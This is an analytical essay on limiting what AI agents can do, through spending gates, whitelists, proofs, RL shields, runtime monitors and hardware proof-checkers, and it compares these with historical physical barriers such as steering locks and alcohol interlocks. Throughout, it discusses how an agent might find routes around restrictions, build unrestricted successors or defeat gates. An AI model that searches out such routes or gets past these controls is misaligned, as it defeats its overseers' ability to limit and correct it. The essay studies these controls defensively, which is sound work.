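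Partial restrictions are more useful when the agent has no incentive to cause the outcome and the danger is error. An agent that misplaces a decimal point will not look for another way to cause the loss when its transfer is rejected, so the cap on each transfer would prevent that mistake even though it leaves four routes open. A block on errors is useful roughly in proportion to how common those errors are, whereas blocking one of five easy routes may do almost nothing to stop an agent that searches for alternatives.

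Whether another route to the outcome stays open depends on the setting. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a case where none does. If a program may not play in the centre, one can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them can replace it. The argument applies to settings too rich for such a check, which, according to the entry, include almost every real one. Its remedy is to list what a system may do instead of what it may not. The firm would then permit the agent to order certain goods from certain suppliers up to a certain price, and block everything else.

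Such a list, often called a whitelist, blocks the actions nobody thought of as well as the ones somebody did. This solves much of the problem of unknown arrows. It does not deal with combinations, because all eight £2,000 transfers could be on the list. The firm still has to check that no sequence of permitted actions adds up to the loss, but that is much less work than checking every sequence of possible actions. The list also makes the agent less useful, because the agent cannot take up a good offer from an unlisted supplier.

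Tax law is a slightly unfair comparison. It has to leave nearly all economic life open, so it works as a list of exceptions to general freedom. An unusual number of people also look for gaps in it. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes thousands of tax lawyers and accountants who examine every line for weaknesses, and cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017. Lobbyists asked for some of the gaps, such as a tax break for oil and gas partnerships in the 2017 law, and those reflect politics more than the difficulty of drafting. A firm that exempts payroll from its daily cap also creates a gap deliberately, though for a better reason, and an agent can use that gap just as it can use an oversight.

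Legal systems also survive their loopholes. *Can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that loopholes probably can't be eliminated but can still be managed. Legislators draft more carefully and amend the law when a workaround becomes common. The post calls these methods leaky and slow, and predicts that they will get worse if AI speeds up legal work. Amendment also works only if people can recover from the first loss. A firm that loses £10,000 can learn from it and close the route, but closing the route would be no use after a loss that nobody could recover from.

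In the discussion below the Arbital entry, a commenter called Paul questions the assumption that a machine will search for the best plan. He says that a system which maximises a stated goal apart from a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", and he expects sensible developers to build something else. The reply is that other designs will probably end up searching for the best plan too, once somebody works out the details. Neither offers evidence, and only experiments can settle how far today's agents search in this way.

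### What a gate can do to a fast searcher

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that superintelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent can get around restrictions on its actions. The agent would have to find a flaw that leads to critical authority, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. How hard each step is depends on the particular system. Luuk concedes that restricting what agents can do is ultimately futile if every sufficiently complex system has such a flaw and a superintelligent agent will find it.

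He supports his case for restriction with a simulation. An agent tries to improve its capabilities by testing hypotheses, some of which become available only after it has confirmed others. In the digital version, nine useless hypotheses accompany every one that might be productive, and each test takes one unit of time. A number β between 0 and 1 represents intelligence. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance that its next pick is productive is

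β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 regular. When productive hypotheses are rare, r is close to zero and the ratio of the two agents' chances approaches 0.9/0.1, so the superintelligent agent is at most about nine times as fast. It is faster because it wastes fewer tests, since intelligence cannot shorten the tests themselves.

He then added authorisation steps, or gates, that made ten of the hypotheses take 20 times as long to test. He chose the ten that the most other hypotheses depended on. Over 100 runs without gates, the regular agent took 90.3 units of time on average to finish and the superintelligent agent took 10.5, which made it 8.6 times as fast. With gates they took 146 and 51.5, and the advantage fell to 2.8 times. In a physical version, where every test took 100 units and a gate multiplied that by five, the advantage fell from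 8.9 times to 5.5.

Luuk concludes that gates disproportionately slow the more intelligent agent. This is true in relative terms, since the gates made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. In absolute terms, they delayed the regular agent more, by about 56 units compared with 41. The superintelligent agent's relative speed advantage shrinks mainly because both agents now spend much of their time waiting, and intelligence does not shorten the wait. Even with the gates, the superintelligent agent finished well before the regular agent did without them.

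The simulation also assumes that agents cannot bypass a gate, so the results show how valuable a chokepoint is if one exists, but leave open whether a real system has any. Luuk could place his gates where most progress depended on them because his program had generated the whole graph, whereas a firm has no such graph of its own systems. His gates also never block an agent permanently. All the agents finished at about the same level of capability, so the gates delayed the outcome without preventing it. He describes the simulation as an illustration of his framework, not an empirical model of AI systems in use, and asks other researchers to test the effect on real agents.

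Delay matters because it gives people time to notice a problem and say no. Luuk accepts that delay offers no protection when an agent gets past the controls and acts before anyone can respond, typically in machine-speed financial transfers. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring several people to approve an action or to turn a physical key. He also expects commercial pressure against such gates, since people usually buy agents to save time.

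The firm could replace its daily cap with a gate of this kind. The bank would hold any payment that would take the day's total above £10,000 until two employees had approved it on devices that the agent cannot operate. Payroll would then be paid a little late instead of not at all. The gate would be a cut for the four routes through the bank only if the two employees refused every bad payment, so they would have to check a supplier's new bank details with the supplier rather than the agent. The firm would still need a separate block on credit, because it would already owe the money by the time the supplier's invoice reached the bank.

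## Whether a design can be proved to close every route

The purchasing firm can pay testers to look for gaps in its payment gate and its block on credit, but testers can report only the routes they find. A proof of safety would show that no sequence of permitted actions, even one nobody has thought of, leads to the prohibited outcome. Engineers already prove such properties for chip designs and some critical software. Proving them for AI agents is harder because agents often act in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

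### What a proof of safety contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, and produces a proof that others can audit.

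For the purchasing agent, all three can be very small. Let T be the total that the firm has paid or agreed to pay today because of the agent's orders. An order of value x raises T to T + x, and the specification is that T never exceeds £10,000. Every order goes through a gate, which accepts it only if

T + x ≤ 10,000.

The proof starts at the beginning of the day, when T is zero and the limit holds. If the limit holds before an order, it also holds afterwards, because the gate rejects any order that would break it. It therefore holds after any number of orders in any sequence. The proof doesn't require anyone to list the routes or know how the agent chooses its orders.

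But the proof is about T, not the firm's losses. Suppose the agent pays £500 for a service contract with a £15,000 cancellation fee. The world model left out cancellation fees, so the gate adds only £500 to the total and the proof remains valid, yet the firm could now lose more than £10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. They also compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better steel presumably helped too, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for its own weak points. Still, engineers can use a theory to calculate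 the load on a bridge before it is built, which they could not do with only a list of past failures.

### How a shield works

Some of the clearest proofs concern reinforcement learning agents, which try actions and come to prefer those that earn a reward. Such an agent may have to do something dangerous before it learns not to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a program called a shield between the agent and its environment to block dangerous actions during and after training.

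One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and must learn to keep the water hot using as little energy as possible. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

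The designers write down these rules and a rough description of the tank, which gives only the limits on each flow, and combine the two into a game. The environment chooses how the water level changes within those limits, and the agent chooses what to do with the valve. The game has 602 states, which track the water level and how recently the valve moved.

An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that break no rule and deletes any state in which the environment can make a move that leaves the agent without a safe reply. Each deletion may remove a safe reply that another state depended on, so the algorithm repeats until no more states need deleting. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a remaining state.

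This makes the shield stricter than the rules it enforces. A tank holding 94 litres breaks no rule, but the shield stops the agent from opening the valve then. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and if 6 litres flowed in and none flowed out, the tank would be full. At 93 litres, the same worst case ends at 99, so the shield allows it. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before the agent was allowed to reopen a closed valve.

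Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never breaks the rules as long as the environment behaves as described. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the description, the agent could not be sure of avoiding a violation after taking it. Neither result depends on how the agent learns.

They tested shields on the water tank, on robots in two small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing a shield took about two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. Shielding sometimes affected what the agent learned. In the larger grid world, the only shielded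 robot to find the best path was one that submitted three ranked choices at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected them.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield always corrects the agent's mistakes, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the operators have to leave the shield on after training.

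### When nobody knows the environment exactly

If the inlet pipe can actually deliver 3 litres a second, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. The shield only has to work in environments that match the description, so any departure from the description counts as a win for the agent in the game. The grid-world tests used exact descriptions, so they could not measure how much an inaccurate one matters.

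*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that learn the environment from samples. Suppose an agent on a slippery floor slides the wrong way in 30 of 100 trials. A simple shield would take the probability of sliding to be 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval for that one probability runs from about 0.21 to 0.40. The new shield uses whichever value in the interval is worst for safety. It can allow some risk. The designer sets a maximum probability of breaking the rules, and the shield keeps the total risk from the agent's choices within that limit.

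They compared the two methods on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of the game *Pacman*. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields that relied on single estimates frequently fell short of the required level of safety, though the agents using them often earned high rewards. The shields that allowed for uncertainty always met the requirement, but their agents earned lower rewards when samples were few. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the smallest samples were not enough to build such a shield. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, with results averaged over three training runs, so it could not have detected rare failures. Confidence about those has to come from the proof, which holds only if the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals. The experiments set the confidence that they do at 95%.

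No number of trials can show by itself that an event is impossible. If the agent has never slid through a wall in 20,000 trials, sliding through a wall may be impossible or just very rare. For their proof, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have to assume either that they know which events are possible, or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 in 100, a run of 1,000 trials will miss a given possible event in at most about one run in 23,000. The purchasing firm's testers had the same difficulty with routes they had never seen.

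### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is a related method for systems too complex to verify. A main controller, which may be a neural network, operates the system. A monitor checks for danger and hands control to a much simpler controller if the system gets close to an unsafe state. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the handover and the simple controller. The oldest form of this design is called Simplex. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) summarises two later studies of such designs, from 2019 and 2024. Both studies give formal guarantees, but these hold only under the assumptions of their models.

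The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Imagine a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, with a reserve controller that can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second lets the car travel 2 metres between checks, so it has to take over once the gap falls below 42 metres. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes a dry road will intervene too late.

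The method also needs a safe state that a simple controller can reach. For the purchasing agent, the reserve controller could refuse all new orders. A vehicle or a medical device, like Perez's chemical plant, may be dangerous to stop abruptly, so Ahn wants the reserve controller to keep it running in a restricted mode. It is much less clear what a simple controller could do for an agent that runs a hospital's computer network, because keeping the network running safely is most of the agent's job.

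### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to control all powerful AI. The plan relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they may be very hard to find. In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The recipient runs a small program to check the proof and does not have to trust the software's author. An untrustworthy AI system could then write both the software and the proof, since even a superintelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

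They would build the checker into hardware. A processor would not run any program without a valid proof, and drones, robots and factories would check each action against a formal specification before carrying it out. Other rules would control who may change the specifications, such as by requiring a vote. In their account, people would comply with these "provable contracts" because violation would be "provably physically impossible", so courts would not have to threaten them with punishment.

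Like Kerr's golf cart, such a chip is physically able to do what its lock is meant to prevent. The restriction therefore holds only while the checker works and nobody can obtain a chip without one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan needs global industry standards, because a company could bypass the plan by buying unrestricted chips elsewhere.

Tegmark and Omohundro also predict, in what they call a controversial part of the plan, that most programs running on these chips will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. AI would instead help to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. People have proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make such work routine, and cite a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6% of the theorems in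 a large mathematical library. Better theorem provers help to find proofs, but they do not by themselves supply a statement worth proving about a language model or turn the model into code that anyone could check.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for less. They accept a bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and it applies to the AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. A firm could therefore prove something about the gate without verifying the agent. The paper lists Dalrymple's affiliation as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funds one of the researchers behind the 2026 shields through a grant for "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification". Those shields have the kind of quantitative guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, for tasks about as complicated as *Pacman* where a simulator can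 run thousands of trials of every action. An office agent can write any message to anyone, and nobody can simulate everyone who might reply.

### The model, the specification and the machine

Andrew Dickson has objected to formal verification as a route to AI safety because proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. The overflowing tank and the shields that relied on single estimates are examples of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by asking that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. They also allow for several competing models, so that the guarantee does not depend on any single model being right.

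A model that includes more than can actually happen works for a water tank, because its designers can overstate the flow and lose only a few litres of useful capacity. It works less well where people are part of the environment. A cautious model of the purchasing agent's emails would have to include the possibility that any message might persuade an employee to pay a false invoice, and a shield built on that model would block every message. The firm could instead put the employee's payments through the same gate as the agent's, so that the proof no longer depends on what the employee believes. This seems to be the better general strategy, because when a designer cannot predict part of the world, it is often easier to stop the outcome from depending on that part than to model it.

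Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Proving anything about this rule requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications or defining harm separately for each setting. Ahn describes a choice between a rule too broad for a machine to apply and one so narrow that it misses serious harms nobody foresaw.

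Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable specifications are easy to write, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But they also report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A lock that provably opened only for the correct code would have opened for anyone who guessed eight zeros. The lock's specification would be easy to write because it leaves out the difficult part, making sure that only the right people have the code.

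Finally, hardware wears out, and people can tamper with it. A world model can include this by giving each component a probability of failure, but the result then bounds the risk of the outcome instead of showing that it is impossible. Tampering is harder to quantify because an attacker will target the weakest component. Ahn states that the design offers no unconditional guarantee if an attacker takes over the gate or the key that authenticates its rules, so people still have to guard and inspect the machine that checks the proofs.

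A valid proof is still useful because it shows that any failure must come from the model, the specification or the equipment, so inspectors know where to look. Instead of searching through everything the agent might do, the purchasing firm would have a few questions to answer, such as whether every order passes through the gate and whether any contract can cost more than its price.

### What the undecidability result rules out

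In a 2021 paper on whether people could contain a superintelligence, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This result seems to threaten the whole approach of governing AI systems by making prohibited actions physically impossible.

Their argument builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops. Since this would work for any harmless P, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a perfect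 harm checker cannot exist.

The result applies to a checker that has to give the right answer for every program. A governor can settle for one that never approves a harmful program. Such a checker will inevitably reject some harmless programs too, but that may be acceptable. In proof-carrying code, for example, the processor runs a program only if someone supplies a proof that it is safe, so the processor doesn't have to work that out itself.

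Designers can also choose systems for which the question can be answered. The water-tank game has only 602 states, so an algorithm is certain to finish examining them all. The proof that the purchasing gate keeps T from exceeding £10,000 does not depend on analysing the agent, so it holds for any program, including one whose behaviour is undecidable. The result does rule out a plan to let AI systems run without restriction and rely on a perfect scanner to pick out the dangerous ones.

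Every real computer has a finite memory, so its behaviour is also decidable in theory, but even a small computer has far too many possible states to examine in practice. The number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than undecidability, and it is why the shields above use coarse descriptions of their environments.

### Restricted systems that build unrestricted ones

Suppose the purchasing agent orders a new purchasing program for £3,000, and the firm installs it and gives the program its own access to the bank. The agent has stayed within its limit, and the proof about its gate is still correct. But the new program's payments do not go through the gate, so it can lose any amount.

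*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in a different setting, asking how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that its AI systems cannot or will not help it do so. But AI systems already help develop their successors, so a guarantee about today's system means little if that system can help build a successor that the guarantee does not cover.

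A possible solution is for each system to help build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee, including this condition. If the first system satisfies the condition and every system enforces it correctly, the guarantee holds for every later system, by the same kind of reasoning as in the proof about T. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of one system, let alone many generations. Success would also be dangerous, because people could not correct a rule that no successor can drop, and someone could use the same method to lock in a malicious rule.

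They add that an AI system may contribute to a dangerous technology that works without AI. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also prevent much useful research. Even perfect restrictions on one line of systems would not reassure a rival who suspected a secret system outside that line.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would deal with succession by restricting the hardware instead of relying on each AI system to restrict the next. Compliant chips would run a successor only if it had a valid proof, whoever built it. This avoids having to preserve a disposition from one generation to the next, but it works only if successors can't run on other chips. The purchasing firm can do something similar on a small scale by having the bank accept instructions only from the gate. A new purchasing program could then spend money only through the gate, unless someone at the firm persuaded the bank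 to change the arrangement.

### A gate that nobody has built

Ahn's paper sets out in detail what such a gate would need. Under its Forbidden-Boundary Principle, an AI agent must not carry out consequential actions outside boundaries that people have authorised in advance. The name comes from the forbidden tree in Genesis, which Ahn uses only as an analogy.

An independent gate would examine each external action and allow it, hold it for review or deny it. For example, an assistant that analyses patent documents could search public records freely, but the gate would deny any attempt to send an unpublished application to an unapproved address. The gate would check again at the moment of execution, in case the authorisation had expired. If the check was inconclusive for an irreversible and dangerous action, the gate would not allow it. After a serious violation, the system could restart only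 if someone independent approved.

The design works only if every action within its scope passes through the same gate and nobody can alter the rules without permission. Ahn lists these as obligations that an engineer would have to meet, and states that the paper contains no prototype, experimental data or proof that the design meets them. The obligations do show what evidence would be needed to establish that the gate works.

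Ahn proposes comparing three versions of the same application: one that only filters the model's output, one with the gate, and one with an established form of runtime assurance, where feasible. Researchers would measure how often prohibited actions took effect, how often attackers got past the controls, and how often the gate blocked legitimate actions. They would judge success by what happened outside the system, since the model's output may describe an action as refused even though it went through. They would also have to record the harm caused by interruptions, such as delayed medical treatment.

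## What physical barriers have done to human conduct and machinery

Nobody has built the gate that Ahn describes, but people have long used physical barriers to stop each other from doing things, and some governments kept good enough records to show what happened afterwards. The most informative cases are those where a barrier blocked one way of reaching an outcome and left others open.

Some of the people who used the closed route may turn to another method, place, time or target. Criminologists call this displacement. One can express it as a fraction:

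share displaced = extra harm through other routes / harm that the closed route no longer causes.

A share of 0 means that everyone who met the barrier gave up, and a share of 1 means that the barrier changed how the harm happened but not how much of it there was. It is hard to tell how much of the harm through other routes is extra, because that harm may have been rising or falling anyway.

### Steering locks

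A steering-column lock holds the steering wheel still when the key is out, so a thief who starts the engine without the key cannot steer the car away. According to Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, West Germany required an anti-theft device on all but the slowest new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of existing ones until the end of June 1962 to comply. The rules allowed several devices, but manufacturers chose the steering lock. Britain instead relied on a voluntary agreement, under which manufacturers fitted locks to new models from 1970 and to all new cars from 1971. The agreement did not cover motorcycles or existing cars.

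British thieves therefore had plenty of cars without locks to choose from. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) used thefts in London's Metropolitan Police District to test whether the locks reduced crime or only moved it. New cars made up 20.9% of the stolen vehicles in the sample in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973. Thefts of motor vehicles across the country rose by 42% over the same period. If thefts in the sample grew at the same rate, thefts of new cars fell by about two-thirds. The lock worked on the cars that had it, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

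The Home Office report *Reducing criminal opportunity* notes that theft had already been rising in the 1960s, so older cars would probably have become riskier to own even without the locks. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the increase was displacement.

In West Germany, where owners had to fit locks to almost every car within a year, thefts of all motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. The immediate effect on car theft is unknown because separate figures for cars begin only in 1963. Researchers' earlier belief that car theft fell by 63% is unreliable because, as Webb explains, the German figures behind it included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards. Thefts per registered car kept falling through the rest of the 1960s and the 1970s, while thefts from inside cars rose strikingly.

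Mopeds and motorcycles made up at least 40% of West German vehicle thefts in every year from 1963, and 70% by 1980. Thieves may have switched from cars to small mopeds, some of which were too slow for the law to cover. Or the steering lock may be less effective on a motorcycle, since a thief can lift the front wheel and push the machine away. Webb considers both explanations, and the figures are not enough to tell which is right.

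Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles dropped sharply after 1980, following a law on motorcycle helmets. Presumably people who stole motorcycles on impulse rarely had helmets with them, and riders without one now stood out. Car theft did not rise, although some thieves should have gone back to cars if they simply moved to whatever was easiest to steal. Webb takes this as support for a suggestion by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Patricia Harris that locking all the cars at once had ended young people's habit of stealing them.

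Britain's slower approach eventually showed some benefit. Between 1980 and 1990 the annual rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while the rate of theft from vehicles doubled from 154 to 319. But police recovered a shrinking proportion of the stolen cars. Stolen cars usually turn up again after a joyride but not after a professional sells them abroad, so Webb concludes that the locks mostly stopped casual thieves. Some owners of the missing cars were probably committing insurance fraud. A determined thief could also defeat the lock. London's police reported in 1971 that their traffic officers could get past many of the new locks when they had to move badly parked cars.

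The American evidence is weaker. Cars with steering locks made up nearly 58% of those on the road in 1974 but 45% of those stolen. However, the survey had no figures from before the locks were introduced, and the cars without locks were older, so they may have been stolen more often for other reasons, such as where their owners parked them.

### Displacement across 102 evaluations

Car theft could be unusual, so it helps to look at many kinds of crime together. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting to make a specific crime harder or riskier there, typically with measures such as better locks, fences and street lights. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 evaluations had data that allowed some check for displacement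 or its opposite, with 574 checks in all. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with either effect.

Guerette and Bowers observed displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, in 26% of the checks. In 27% they observed the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that the measure does not protect. For example, a burglar who has heard about new locks in a neighbourhood but does not know which houses have them may avoid the whole neighbourhood. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare displacement with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction.

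These percentages are shares of checks rather than of crimes, so an evaluation with twenty checks counts twenty times as much as an evaluation with one. Evaluators also find displacement only where they look for it, so one who counts burglaries in the next street will miss burglars who took up fraud. Many of the measures work partly by making people afraid of being caught, so the review is not specifically about physical barriers. For ordinary crime, the review supports the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's view that displacement is the exception, but it gives no reason to expect the same percentage from any particular barrier.

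### The change in Britain's household gas

Suicide statistics are the strongest evidence against a simple version of the idea that people are more likely to switch to another method when one is blocked if they badly want the outcome. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain's gas suppliers gradually replaced poisonous household gas with nonpoisonous gas. They did this mainly for economic reasons, so the timing was unrelated to trends in suicide.

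Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a reduction of 35%. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963, or about 2,290, and for almost none in 1975. Deaths by all other methods therefore rose from about 3,430 to at most 3,690. If they would otherwise have stayed level, then

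share displaced ≈ 260 / 2,290 ≈ 0.11.

Roughly nine in ten of the deaths by gas did not reappear as deaths by other methods. The share that did reappear could be even smaller than one in ten, because suicide was increasing in most other European countries during these years and the other methods might have become more common in Britain anyway. Clarke and Mayhew conclude that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts without people turning to other methods.

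The national total hides differences between groups. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that between 1960 and 1971 deaths by gas fell in every age and sex group, in step with the gas becoming less poisonous. He thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern. But deaths by other methods generally increased, markedly so in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) found that such increases partly offset the benefit among women and younger men. Among older men there was little offset, and most other methods also became less common. The change in the gas supply cannot easily explain the decline in other methods, so something else was probably also reducing suicide among older men, and the simple calculation above may overstate the effect of the change in supply.

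The results from other countries are less clear. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) later compared England and Wales with Scotland and the Netherlands, where the same change had a smaller effect on total suicides. They argued that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit there, but accepted that their figures could not rule out displacement. The evidence for England and Wales is still hard to dismiss, because total suicides fell by a third while other methods remained available.

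### Alcohol interlocks

Researchers have tested the alcohol interlock more rigorously than the other barriers because they could assign it to drink-drivers at random. In a trial in Maryland, 1,387 repeat drink-drivers received either an interlock for a year or the usual penalty. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* reports that 2.4% of the interlock group committed an alcohol-related traffic violation in that year, compared with 6.7% of the others. The difference did not last into the year after the devices came off.

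This was the only randomised trial in the 2004 review summarised in Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*. Ten other controlled studies had results in the same direction, though most of the research was of poor quality. The review found no evidence of benefit after the interlock was removed. A second Maryland trial, in which drivers kept the device for two years, had a more hopeful result. According to Blueprints, their rate of alcohol-related offences was 36% lower than the comparison group's during those two years and 32% lower in the next two.

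The newest large evaluation is *The effectiveness of alcohol interlocks* (2022), by Sara Rahman of BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales in Australia. It covers a programme that began in 2015. First-time offenders with a blood alcohol reading of 0.15 or more had to choose between an interlock and a long driving ban, while those just below that level did not. Drivers with readings of 0.149 and 0.151 are presumably much alike, so a sudden change in reoffending at the threshold probably reflects the programme. Rahman estimates that the interlock reduced repeat drink-driving by 86%, or 11 percentage points, among those who started the programme, with a smaller reduction in the two years afterwards.

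The 86% is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same evaluation. Among drivers somewhat below the threshold, only 3.3% reoffended during the period, so their rate could not have fallen by 11 points. Among drivers somewhat above it, including those who never fitted a device, 2.0% reoffended. These figures suggest that the effect is real but its size is less certain. Rahman also compared everyone the programme covered with drivers it did not cover, before and after it began. By this measure, repeat drink-driving fell by 43% over both three and five years. Transport for NSW (2024) still relied on the 2022 work when it summarised the programme's results.

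By April 2020 the authorities had recorded 243 breaches of the programme, and in 199 of them the driver had no interlock installed. Only 38 involved a device that was not working, had been bypassed, or had been blown into by someone else. Successful tampering may often go unnoticed, so the real proportions could differ. Only 56% of eligible offenders started the programme, and only 43% of those in the group with the most serious offences did. Installation and servicing cost more than $2,000 a year.

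Drink-driving offences are only an indirect measure of the outcome that matters most, deaths and injuries. Rahman found no significant effect on crashes, but crashes were so rare that her study could easily have missed an effect. She cites two American studies that compared states over time and linked laws requiring interlocks for all offenders to fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes. The reduction was 15% in one study and 7% to 8% in the other. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of interlock laws from those of other changes in the same states.

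An interlock can be useful even if it doesn't reduce drinking. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a Canadian study that used blood, hair and urine tests to measure how much 300 offenders drank. Over time, drivers on interlocks triggered fewer lockouts, but the tests showed no change in their total drinking. The drivers had apparently learned to drink when they did not need to drive. This too is displacement, but the new behavior is much less dangerous to other people, so a regulator has little reason to object.

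### How a machine interlock works

In all these cases, the barrier had to stop people who might look for a way around it. Machinery is a simpler problem because the danger is usually a fault or an operator's mistake. An interlock prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state unless a stated condition holds. In a microwave oven, the door must be shut. Closing it presses switches that complete the circuit, so opening it cuts the power directly, without a program having to detect that the door is open.

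Engineers also have to consider how the interlock will fail. A loose wire stops the oven just as an open door does, so that failure is safe. A switch that sticks in the closed position is dangerous because the oven could run with the door open. Ovens therefore commonly have more than one switch, and often another that blows a fuse if the others stick.

Some factories use the same key for a machine's power switch and for the guard around its moving parts. The machine runs only while the key is turned in the switch, and a worker has to turn the power off to take the key out. He therefore cannot have the guard open while the machine is running, unless someone has made a second key.

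Designers can also build an interlock in software. A sensor detects the position of the door, and a program controls whether the machine gets power. A software interlock is cheaper than a switch, easier to change, and able to handle more complicated conditions. But the protection depends on the program being correct. If the same program also operates the machine, one error can both create the dangerous state and disable the check that should have caught it.

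### The Therac-25

In the 1980s, such errors harmed patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what went wrong.

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam roughly a hundred times stronger, which the machine fired at a metal target to produce the X-rays. A filter behind the target evened out and weakened the radiation before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The machine was dangerous when the strong beam was on with no target or filter in its path.

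The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against overdoses. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of these out of a later model, the Therac-25, and relied more on software. In its safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

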